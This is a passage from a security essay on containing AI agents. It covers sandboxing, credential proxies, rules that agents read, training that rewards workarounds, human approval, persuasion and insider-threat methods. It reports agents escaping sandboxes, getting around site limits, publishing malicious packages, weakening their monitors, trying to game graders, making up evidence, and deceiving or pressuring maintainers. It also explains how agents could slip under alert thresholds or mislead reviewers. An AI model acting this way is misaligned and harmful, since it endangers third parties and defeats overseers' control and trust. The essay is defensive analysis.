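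Microsoft's engineers, like Anthropic's, moved the harness out of the agent's reach and kept real login credentials out of the microVM where the agent's code runs. A proxy adds a short-lived credential to an outgoing request, but only in exchange for a placeholder. Each placeholder works once, for a single tool call, destination and operation. An agent with a placeholder for pushing code to one repository can't use it on another.

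This would have prevented the GitHub incident, and blocking unapproved destinations would have stopped the upload. Neither measure addresses the saved secret, which reached the agent as ordinary data in a file it was supposed to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model.

In the fourth incident, Microsoft had told the agent to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, but the logging service failed after the third. The agent matched the situation to an earlier one in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. Even a narrow, single-use credential would not have prevented this, because it would have allowed the agent to shut down that machine.

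Microsoft currently has a person approve every change. Mehta and Agarwal consider this safe but too blunt, since restarting a test machine requires the same approval as shutting down a critical one. Their team is building a separate check of the operation, its target and whether the evidence for the operation is current and complete. Such a check could have detected that two of the five safety checks were missing. Mehta and Agarwal describe this as the least settled part of the design.

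The agent also serves people with different permissions, which creates the confused deputy problem again. For example, someone with few permissions could teach the agent a behavior that later affects an administrator's session. Before the model starts work, Microsoft therefore uses the caller's role to decide which tools, memories and credentials are available. An administrator can lend the agent temporary permissions, but according to Microsoft's documentation, an action still fails if the administrator also lacks the permissions it requires.

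It is unclear how widely the approval rule applies. Microsoft's product documentation advises customers to start in a mode where they approve the agent's proposals, then switch to an autonomous mode once they are confident in how the agent handles a situation. Mehta and Agarwal also acknowledge that their team recently had to close some gaps, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action through a different tool.

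Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker has complete control of the agent. The agent has no direct connection to the system that controls the cluster. It sends each request to a gateway, which checks both the tool and the values the agent supplies to it. The gateway has to check the values because a request to run ten copies of a service and a request to run none use the same tool. The cluster then checks the request against a second set of rules, which still apply if an attacker gets around the gateway.

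When a request needs approval, the reviewer sees exactly what would change. The approval covers only that tool with those arguments, and it expires, so an agent can't get approval for a harmless request and then use it for a harmful one. The design also encourages agents to propose changes instead of making them directly, so people can review each change and have a history they can use to reverse it.

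Neither design comes with figures on how much harm it prevents or how much useful work it blocks. Podala Narasimha proposes experiments that would add the layers one at a time and measure both. He expects some harmful actions to comply with every policy. His sample rules, for example, stop an agent from reducing a service to zero copies but not from reducing it from 50 copies to 1, which could make a busy service almost as useless. In production, that request would go to a person, who would have to notice that the number was wrong.

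## Workloads that read the rules written for them

An agent with a narrow credential can still misuse the permissions its task requires. Operators try to prevent this with written instructions, such as telling the agent to change only the order it was asked about. The agent reads these instructions, and it may also read its settings files, the operator's documentation and published research about the tests it is taking. The tenant model's fifth assumption is that this reading makes no difference, because a rule binds a tenant equally well whether or not the tenant knows about it.

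### Open design

The assumption follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design, from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They wrote that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" (quoted in Shostack, *Friday Star Wars*), but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. Many reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check for themselves that it is good enough.

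A locksmith can publish the drawings of a lock without endangering anyone whose key is still secret. If a thief copies one key, its owner can replace it cheaply. If the lock's safety depended on secret drawings, a single leak would endanger every owner.

Operators of shared machines have often made exceptions to this principle without consequence, because few tenants study the defences around them. But an agent can read a long manual in seconds, and it can often access the rules. When the login token for Microsoft's cloud-repair agent expired, the agent read the source code of its own harness.

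### Which rules still work once an agent has read them

An operator can test a rule by assuming that the agent has a complete and accurate copy of it. If the operator's systems would still refuse every request that causes the forbidden effect, letting the agent read the rule does no harm. But if the agent could use its copy to find a permitted request that causes the same effect, the rule depended on the agent not knowing what it said.

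| Rule | What the agent learns by reading it | Does it still work? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's credential does not permit deletion | That trying to delete is pointless | Yes |
| No network path leads to the payroll server | That trying to connect is pointless | Yes |
| A list of forbidden commands or addresses | Which names to avoid | Mainly against accidents |
| An alert when anyone copies over 1,000 records an hour | How fast it can copy unnoticed | It only slows the agent |
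| A decoy credential that sets off an alarm | Which credential to leave alone | Only if the agent can't tell which one it is |
| A test made to look like real use | How to recognise the test | Only if the agent can't recognise it |

A missing permission and a closed network path keep working because they block the effect itself, however the agent words its request. The agent might look for a flaw in the software that enforces them, but it would have learned as much from a refusal as from reading the rule. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations. In those that used the company's own sandbox software, reviewers found no model that had broken the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources, but models did exploit mistakes in how people had configured the sandboxes. An agent is therefore bound by the rule that the software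 enforces, which may differ from the one its operator intended.

A list of forbidden names usually blocks only some of the ways to cause an effect. For example, an agent can copy a forbidden program and run it under a new name. A list of permitted items is safer to let an agent read, because anything its writers forgot stays blocked.

An agent that knows an alert threshold can stay just below it. Suppose an alert goes off when an agent copies 1,000 customer records in an hour. An agent that wants 50,000 records could copy 999 an hour and finish in just over two days without triggering the alert. The delay has some value, because someone may notice the copying in another way.

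OpenAI is adding decoys to its research systems. Suppose an agent finds ten credentials, three of which are decoys, and tries three at random. The chance that it sets off an alarm is about 71%. Telling the agent that some are decoys doesn't lower that chance, and might discourage it from trying any, but the chance falls to zero if the agent knows which three to avoid. The operator can therefore disclose that decoys exist, as long as it keeps the list of them where the agent can't read it. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system's design can be public if its keys are secret.

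Tests are harder to protect because an agent can recognise one from many small signs. In September 2026, Anthropic published a study of four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security exercises. Its researchers then recreated one incident in a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

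This could mean that they would have behaved well on a real network, or that calling something a simulation has become a way to justify continuing, as it seems to have been for Mythos 5 on the real internet. The test can't show which is true, and Anthropic is cautious about how far its results apply outside simulations.

### Rules that prompt a workaround

When a request is refused, an ordinary program returns an error or retries, but an agent reads the refusal, which often explains what is blocking it. If a website's refusal explains that certain data requires an access token, the agent learns that a token would get it the data.

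Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody had intended. Two of the report's four categories of behaviour involve working around a restriction instead of stopping. In one, Claude reached data that a site had put behind a token or a fee. In the other, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. A shortened link redirects to the original page, so a filter that checks only the address as written won't recognise the page.

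Claude also ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, and submitted sensitive forms it should have left alone. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

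An agent can also misread an instruction unrelated to security. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the systems monitoring them.

### Rules that did not exist

Agents also act on rules they have only inferred. When OpenAI's agents read the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI had not built that check. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents called an agent "poisoned" once the correct answer had appeared in its transcript by an illegitimate route, because they expected the scorer to search for where the answer first appeared. Some agents warned newcomers not to look at the answers to their own tasks. Others worked on replacing the target program with one they could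 break into, or on altering the transcripts.

Belief in the check seems to have deterred agents from simply submitting the answers they had worked out, but they tried to defeat the check instead. OpenAI found that none of the observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use changed the logs its graders and monitors relied on. The agents knew a good deal about those logs and still could not alter them, as the principle of open design requires.

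A false description of a boundary can do more harm than no description. In all four incidents that Anthropic studied in September, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

Mythos 5 reached the internet and repeatedly described it as part of a simulation. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials that one of those systems leaked to enter a security company's database. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

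Anthropic blames reasoning that was biased towards continuing the task. The false statement can't have been the only cause, because there was plenty of evidence against it, but the statement gave the model a convenient explanation for whatever it found.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the attack was allowed because it could reach the company from the exercise network. If an operator leaves a path open by mistake, an agent may therefore assume that it is allowed to use it.

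### Instructions that make an agent safer

Instructions can change what an AI agent does, sometimes a great deal. But publishing a policy does not make an ordinary tenant's program safer, because the program runs the same code either way and a criminal who rents a server already knows that the operator disapproves.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI created an evaluation of how often a model working on ExploitGym compromises infrastructure outside its task. It compared the short, generic instructions that OpenAI gives research models in evaluations with the harness and system prompt of a released product. The system prompt, which is the standing text a developer places before a user's request, encouraged the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. With the product's harness and prompt, the rate could fall more than 100-fold.

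This is a striking result, but several things limit what an operator can conclude from it:

- OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and writes that the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may describe the best case.
- It published the ratio without the two rates behind it.
- It changed the harness and the prompt together, so the wording may account for only part of the effect.
- It names the product as ChatGPT in one passage and as Codex, its coding agent, in another.

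The missing rates matter most at scale. If 5% of 20,000 agents compromised infrastructure under the generic instructions, that would be 1,000 agents. A 100-fold reduction would leave 10, and any one of them could show other agents how to get out. For someone running a single agent, the same reduction would cut the risk from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000.

Anthropic's September study helps explain when instructions work. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 incident from points near harmful actions and added a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They then counted how often the model stopped:

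| Position of the reminder | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the model's next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder lost more than half its effect after three turns of the model's own work, and the original run lasted more than 1,800 actions. An instruction given at the start of a fresh run might stay effective longer, because these replays began when the model was already misbehaving.

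The content of the message also mattered. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding a record showing that the company was long established lowered this only to about 67%. A banner on the company's own system prohibiting access lowered it to about 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading pages or data. A firm note from the operator prohibiting access lowered it to zero. The model had already identified the company as real, so the useful information was that access was not permitted.

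Instructions can also give an agent an acceptable way to stop. In another of the incidents, an internal research model went looking for other targets after its assigned machine shut down. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from that point with an added instruction saying the model could end a broken task without penalty, and in every replay it ended the task within four turns. But the option has to work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to end an impossible task, but a configuration mistake made the command fail. During the run, it tried seven more times to end the task and also broke into an outside party's machine.

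These replays used invented replies from the surrounding systems, and other models graded most of the results, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the individual percentages.

### Training that rewards getting round limits

An agent can adapt to a rule without reading it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt many tasks and adjusts it to make the behavior that earned rewards more likely. If getting around a limit earns a reward, the operator is training its own tenant to get around limits.

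Suppose 1% of attempts at a task use a forbidden workaround, which succeeds half the time, while legitimate attempts succeed a quarter of the time. In a simplified form of training, each round makes an approach more common in proportion to its success, so the odds of a workaround start at 1 to 99 and double every round. After 7 rounds, 56% of attempts use the workaround, and after 10 rounds, 91%. If the task has no legitimate solution, every attempt that earns a reward uses a workaround.

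OpenAI found real examples in the training of the models involved in the Hugging Face incident. One task required an agent to set a particular time for a post on a test social media site, but the interface had no way to do this. The agent discovered that its browser had full administrator privileges, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time. In another task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it write files where the original was stored, used the flaw to get access to the original and copied it. Both agents received a reward. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but it runs too many to guarantee that every one has a legitimate solution.

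Agents probed infrastructure outside their tasks increasingly often during part of one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. In one such run, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

OpenAI measured these trends by searching the models' written reasoning afterwards, so it may have missed probing that the models did not write about. The rewarded examples make it likely that rewards caused the rise, but this isn't proven, since a model also becomes more capable as it trains and may notice more openings.

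A model rewarded in training for evading some limits may also evade others. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic paper about an experimental model trained on real coding tasks. The paper links cheating for rewards to behaviour nobody had trained, including sabotage of safety tools.

Training can also reduce biased reasoning. Anthropic found such reasoning in some training runs, but it did not become more common as training went on, and adding more tasks aimed at good conduct reduced it. OpenAI is adding automated graders that penalise unsafe behaviour during training.

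Training with such graders can also teach a model to avoid detection. If a grader catches 95 of every 100 workarounds, the other 5 still earn a reward, so more training favours the workarounds it can't detect. An agent could learn to stay under an alert threshold in this way even if the operator had kept the number secret. A developer can reduce the risk by leaving some detectors out of training and using them only to measure the model's behaviour. Human tenants also learn from failed attempts to get past a limit, but cloud operators don't reward them for succeeding.

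### How far instructions count as a security control

An instruction is not a security control by the standard of open design, which requires a control to hold against someone who understands it and wants to get past it. An instruction relies only on the model's tendency to follow it, which prompt injection or a few turns of the model's own work can override. Replit's agent, for example, deleted a live database despite eleven warnings in capital letters.

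Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which discourages abuse by giving a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed. An instruction to an agent also discourages abuse, but the agent can act without following it. Operators can make some instructions more like prescripts. Microsoft told its agent to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine, and the agent went ahead after three. A harness that blocked the shutdown command until all five results had arrived would have enforced the same rule without depending on the agent's judgement.

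Many instructions, such as "Correct the delivery status", can't become prescripts because no program can tell whether the agent has followed them. The evidence supports using such instructions to make harmful actions rarer, but not to justify giving the agent more access. Suppose an agent limited to a test database causes $1,000 of damage in 1 session out of 1,000, for an average loss of $1 per session. Better instructions make damage 100 times rarer, so the operator lets the agent into the live database, where the same mistake costs $1 million. The average loss is now $10 per session, and an attacker who overrides the instructions would increase it further.

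Operators can make instructions more effective by having the harness repeat the task's scope just before each risky action, where the reminder worked best in Anthropic's replays. They should also test the agent with the prompt and harness it will use in deployment, and retest it whenever the model changes. Instructions should state clearly what the agent may and may not touch, and how it can stop if the task proves impossible. They need not reveal alarm thresholds, such as 1,000 records an hour.

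## Human approval and persuasion

Software can check whether an agent is refunding the right order, but not whether the customer deserves the refund. Operators often leave such decisions to a person, who approves or refuses the action before it happens. That person becomes part of the boundary around the agent. The tenant model's sixth assumption is that a tenant can't influence the operator's staff, but an agent that needs approval may write to them hundreds of times a day.

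### How an approval step works

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program that won't start. One approval might go like this:

1. The agent proposes the command `python3 setup.py` and explains that it will install a missing component.
2. The harness's rules don't allow this command automatically, so the harness pauses and shows the developer the command and the explanation.
3. The developer approves or refuses.
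4. If the developer approves, the harness runs the command and returns the result to the agent. If not, it reports the refusal, and the agent may try another route.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of a prompt that gives the user too little information. The command looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file contains, and the agent may have written that file a minute earlier. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in released products show one raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action.

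Most of what the developer has to go on comes from the agent:

| What the developer sees | Who produced it | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the action | The agent | Anything |
| The command | The agent | The contents of the files it runs |
| A report that the tests passed | The agent | Whether the tests ran |
| A list of changed lines | The harness | What the changed program will do |

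An agent's account of its work can be false even when nobody has attacked the agent. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) counts 86 incidents in which a coding agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had. In one, the agent repeatedly claimed to have undone an unauthorised change that was still in place. In another 53 incidents, agents made up evidence such as logs.

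Hostile human tenants also try to deceive staff. A criminal might phone a cloud company's support desk, pretend to be a customer and ask for a new password. Support staff can check the story against records the caller didn't write, for example by calling the number on the account. They seldom hear from any one customer, and don't need the caller's help to finish their own work. A developer who approves an agent's requests knows who is asking, but can't easily check whether the agent has described them truthfully. The developer also wants the agent to finish the job, and may have already approved dozens of its requests that day.

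A reviewer may approve a harmful request without paying attention to it, or may read it and believe the agent. A remedy for the first problem can make the second worse.

### What a 93% approval rate shows

At launch, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, could read files freely but needed permission to change them, run commands or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic's engineers report that users developed approval fatigue within weeks, paying less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them.

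The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 10 of which are bad. At a 93% approval rate, the reviewer refuses 70. Refusals made at random would catch 0.7 bad requests on average, and about 48% of the time they would catch none. But 70 well-chosen refusals could catch all ten:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|
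| Refuses 70 at random | 93% | 0.7 on average |
| Refuses the 10 bad requests and 60 others | 93% | 10 |
| Refuses only the bad requests | 99% | 10 |

The perfect reviewer in the last row has a higher approval rate than Anthropic's users. To measure how well people review, an operator needs their catch rate, the share of bad requests they refuse. The operator can estimate it by planting test requests that look harmful and having the harness discard any that the reviewer approves. If a reviewer refuses 14 out of 20, the catch rate is about 70%, whatever the overall approval rate.

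Other evidence points more directly to inattention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when rushed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some reports involved both). Some users switched the prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session.

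*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire out human reviewers or give them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

### Fewer prompts and automated review

Anthropic then added a sandbox in which Claude Code could work largely without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%. In the example, that would cut 1,000 requests to 160. If all ten bad requests were still among them, about 1 in 16 would be bad instead of 1 in 100. A reviewer with an hour would have about 22 seconds for each request, up from less than 4.

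However, the sandbox may also hide some bad requests from reviewers. A command that deletes the wrong file in the project folder stays inside the boundary, so it now runs without anyone seeing it first. The 84% figure measures how much less people have to review, and the effect on safety depends on what the sandbox allows.

Anthropic's "auto mode" goes further by having a model approve the safer actions. It catches about 83% of "overeager" behaviours, in which the agent does more than the user wanted, before they take effect, and misses about one in six. The 83% is a share of overeager behaviours, whereas the 93% is a share of all requests, so the two figures aren't comparable.

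An automated reviewer doesn't get tired, but text that misleads the agent might mislead the reviewer too. Users may have little or no control over how the reviewer decides. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents for often making people choose between such a reviewer and constant approval prompts.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent is going off track. This can work well when an agent is slowly rewriting the wrong part of a program, but it can't help with an action that does all its damage at once, such as cancelling a stranger's place in a gym class. Anthropic's engineers add that it gets harder to notice an agent going off track as agents write more ambitious commands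 and as people run several agents together.

### Experiments on persuasion

A reviewer who reads every request can still make the wrong decision if the agent argues well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a person, then rated it again. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

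| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

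Much of the AI's advantage on policy questions seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 such claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were poor at spotting false claims. Whether they felt their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

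When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested slower, less obvious persuasion. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert campaign moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

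Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the 2026 US midterm elections. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of those targeted replied.

### How far the experiments apply to approvals

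The main explanation for why AI persuasion has had little effect on elections is that voters can ignore chatbots. This offers reviewers little protection, because their job is to read an agent's requests. The effects of persuasion also fade over months, but that doesn't help reviewers either, since an agent only needs to convince them until they click "approve".

In other respects, security approvals should be harder to influence than political opinions. A reviewer can often check the relevant fact, such as whether anyone still uses the server that the agent wants to shut down. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were instructed to persuade people, whereas an agent asking for approval normally has a different task. Most of the experiments measured opinions, and the donations came out of a £1 bonus, so participants had little money at stake.

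A test with more money at stake found no effect. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) had 572 participants, some of whom acted as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with an adviser and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed the amount. This doesn't contradict the donation experiment, though, because an adviser isn't necessarily trying to change anyone's mind.

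People may also resist an AI less than they would a colleague. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a model argued against participants' opinions on everyday questions, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Participants who knew they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed they were talking to a person, apparently because they saw little point in trying to convince an AI. A reviewer can refuse an agent's request without winning an argument, but may be less likely to raise the objection that would have exposed a problem.

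None of these experiments involved a security decision, so they don't show how often an agent could persuade a reviewer to approve something harmful. The evidence on covert persuasion suggests that operators should worry less about an agent gradually shifting its users' general attitudes and more about its arguments for a particular request. The results on length suggest that limiting how much an agent can write in support of a request would be an easy precaution. Telling tired reviewers to read everything the agent sends could make them easier to persuade, because they would see more of its claims.

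An agent doesn't need to be persuasive if it can lie about what a command does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A false description of a command is manipulation, and even a sceptical reviewer may accept it if the approval prompt contains nothing to check it against.

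### Agents that deceived or pressured people

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, shows that agents sometimes deceive people without being told to. AISI ran agents on a hacking challenge 122 times, with internet access on and some of the developers' safety filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 2.

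In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. It invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes to accept, to approve it. One identity claimed to have reviewed the code, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to other people to try to get them to run harmful code.

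The attempt failed because a maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but notes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

Ten runs in 122 is a poor guide to how often agents will do this. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules, though agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people. AISI also doesn't yet know how far the agent understood that the people were real.

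The maintainer didn't work for AISI, so this isn't strictly a case of a tenant influencing its operator's staff. But the maintainer had the same role as a reviewer, and the agent tried to get approval with false evidence. Reviewers who want a second opinion should therefore get it from someone they know exists, because even a rule requiring two approvers is useless if the agent can invent one of them.

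An agent can also pressure someone who has refused its request. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post attacking his motives and character. Shambaugh did not give in, but a reviewer who expects to be attacked by name may be more likely to approve a change. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the agent's owner steered it.

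### Whether approval can scale

Zenla and Huang argue that approval works only when actions are "rare and legible". Agents act continuously and too fast for anyone to inspect every action, and organisations deploy them largely to take people out of routine work. Zenla and Huang would instead limit the environment so that even a wrong, unreviewed action stays within acceptable bounds.

They are right about routine actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that asks a person about five actions with one that asks about hundreds. Suppose ten of an agent's actions are harmful. The selective guard sends eight of them to an alert reviewer, who catches 90%, or about seven. The other guard sends all ten to a tired reviewer, who catches only 30%, or three.

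Limits on an agent's environment can't replace every approval, because the agent can still do harm with a narrow credential. But if the sandbox handles routine actions, people may have few enough decisions left to review them properly.

The number of refusals also needs a limit, because an agent may keep rewording a refused request. If a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each version of a harmful request, the chance of approving at least one of 20 versions is 64%. The harness can count refusals and stop the session after a few, so the reviewer doesn't have to catch every possible rewording.

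*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests keeping reviewers attentive by deliberately slowing them down, flagging low-quality approvals and moving staff between tasks. These measures take up working time, and users who find them annoying may try to turn them off.

### Descriptions the agent did not write

Showing clearly what an action would do is harder than making approvals rare. The harness or another program outside the agent's control can describe the action's effects, rather than the agent. In *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a command's effects become permanent only after approval, and the system can return the workspace to an earlier snapshot. With a design like this, the developer could see that `python3 setup.py` would delete 312 files and contact an unfamiliar server, and would depend much less on the agent's explanation.

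The description shouldn't be written to win approval either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts written to describe each action without recommending it. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user could recover from a mistake, which would help reviewers decide where to spend their time.

This works best for changes to files, which a computer can list and undo. Nobody can take back a sent email, and a list of recipients won't show that the message is misleading. If the operator uses a second model to write the description, hidden instructions in the agent's files might influence that model too.

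An accurate description of an action may also not be enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie elsewhere. For example, an agent might get permission to make an empty folder public, then a week later ask to copy a customer list into it. The second prompt could correctly describe this as a copy between two company folders, which looks harmless. To warn the reviewer, the system would have to keep track of who can read each folder.

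### Limits that one employee cannot waive

Operators can also take some decisions away from the agent's user. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides for each command whether the sandbox applies. Anthropic's engineers warn that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user's click can cause this process to run a command outside the sandbox. The first version of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, and no component could grant an exception.

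Anthropic chose a stricter design for Cowork because the product's typical user can't be expected to judge a technical command. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop out of the virtual machine to make Cowork more reliable, but kept the limits on which files and network the agent's code can reach. Fixed limits also help when the user has been fooled, as with the Anthropic employee who ran a colleague's harmful prompt. CoSAI likewise wants the component that enforces policy to be outside the agent's reach.

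The drawback is that legitimate exceptions take longer. An employee who needs the agent to contact a new supplier's website may have to wait for an administrator to change the settings, and a company that wants to avoid such delays may set the limits too wide from the start. An agent could also convince its user that it needs more access, and the user could pass the request on to the administrator in good faith.

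The administrator is still in a better position than the user to judge such a request. These requests should be rare, and the administrator isn't waiting for the agent to finish its task. The administrator can also check the request against something the agent didn't write, such as the company's list of approved suppliers.

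## Treating the agent as an insider instead

The tenant model's seventh assumption is that every tenant is a customer whom the operator can identify and hold to a contract, but an agent can't be held to one. It works with the organisation's own files and keys, often alongside its staff, so some security specialists think it resembles an employee more than a customer. The main alternative to the tenant model is to use the methods organisations have developed over decades to protect themselves from their own employees.

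### What makes someone an insider

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. This includes contractors and cleaners as well as staff. CISA counts both accidental and intentional harm by insiders.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has defined an insider more narrowly, as an "adversary" with authorised access. Bunn and Sagan (2014) criticise this definition in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* because it leaves out anyone who means no harm. They studied security failures at nuclear sites, banks, armies and intelligence agencies, and found that well-meaning people had caused some of the serious failures. For example, a man allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear plant to show that its security was poor, hoping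 for a reward.

CoSAI argues that for agents, too, "insider" should describe access and capability, not intent. The same threat model then covers an agent that bypasses a control to finish its task and one that an attacker has hijacked. In CoSAI's example, a simulated user asked Claude Mythos Preview, during an evaluation, to escape its container and send a message. The model did both, emailing the researcher who was evaluating it, and then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. An operator can decide what such an agent may access without knowing why it did this.

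This definition suits agents because they start with access. An outside attacker has to get in first, and an isolation boundary makes that harder. Insider programmes deal with people who are already inside and need to be there, so they address the problem that remains after an operator has narrowed an agent's credentials. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, also notes that agents inside an organisation can pose insider threats.

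Much of the standard advice on insider threats comes from Carnegie Mellon University. *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* (Cappelli, Moore and Shimeall, 2005) recommended separating duties, limiting privileges, and logging and auditing what employees do online. The third edition, from the university's Software Engineering Institute, also recommended cutting off computer access when someone leaves and planning how to respond to an insider incident. Employers also usually screen people before hiring them and rely on the threat of punishment afterwards. Some of these methods work better on agents than on people, and others hardly work on agents at all.

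### Screening

Bunn and Sagan think managers put too much faith in background checks. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at a Russian nuclear facility for many years before he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in 1992. Criminals can also coerce honest employees. In 2004, thieves in Northern Ireland kidnapped the families of the two managers needed to open a bank vault and left with £26 million.

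The closest thing to a background check for an agent is testing before deployment, which can be far more thorough because an operator can have the agent do its actual job thousands of times with invented data. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so the results also apply to other copies that use the same harness and instructions.

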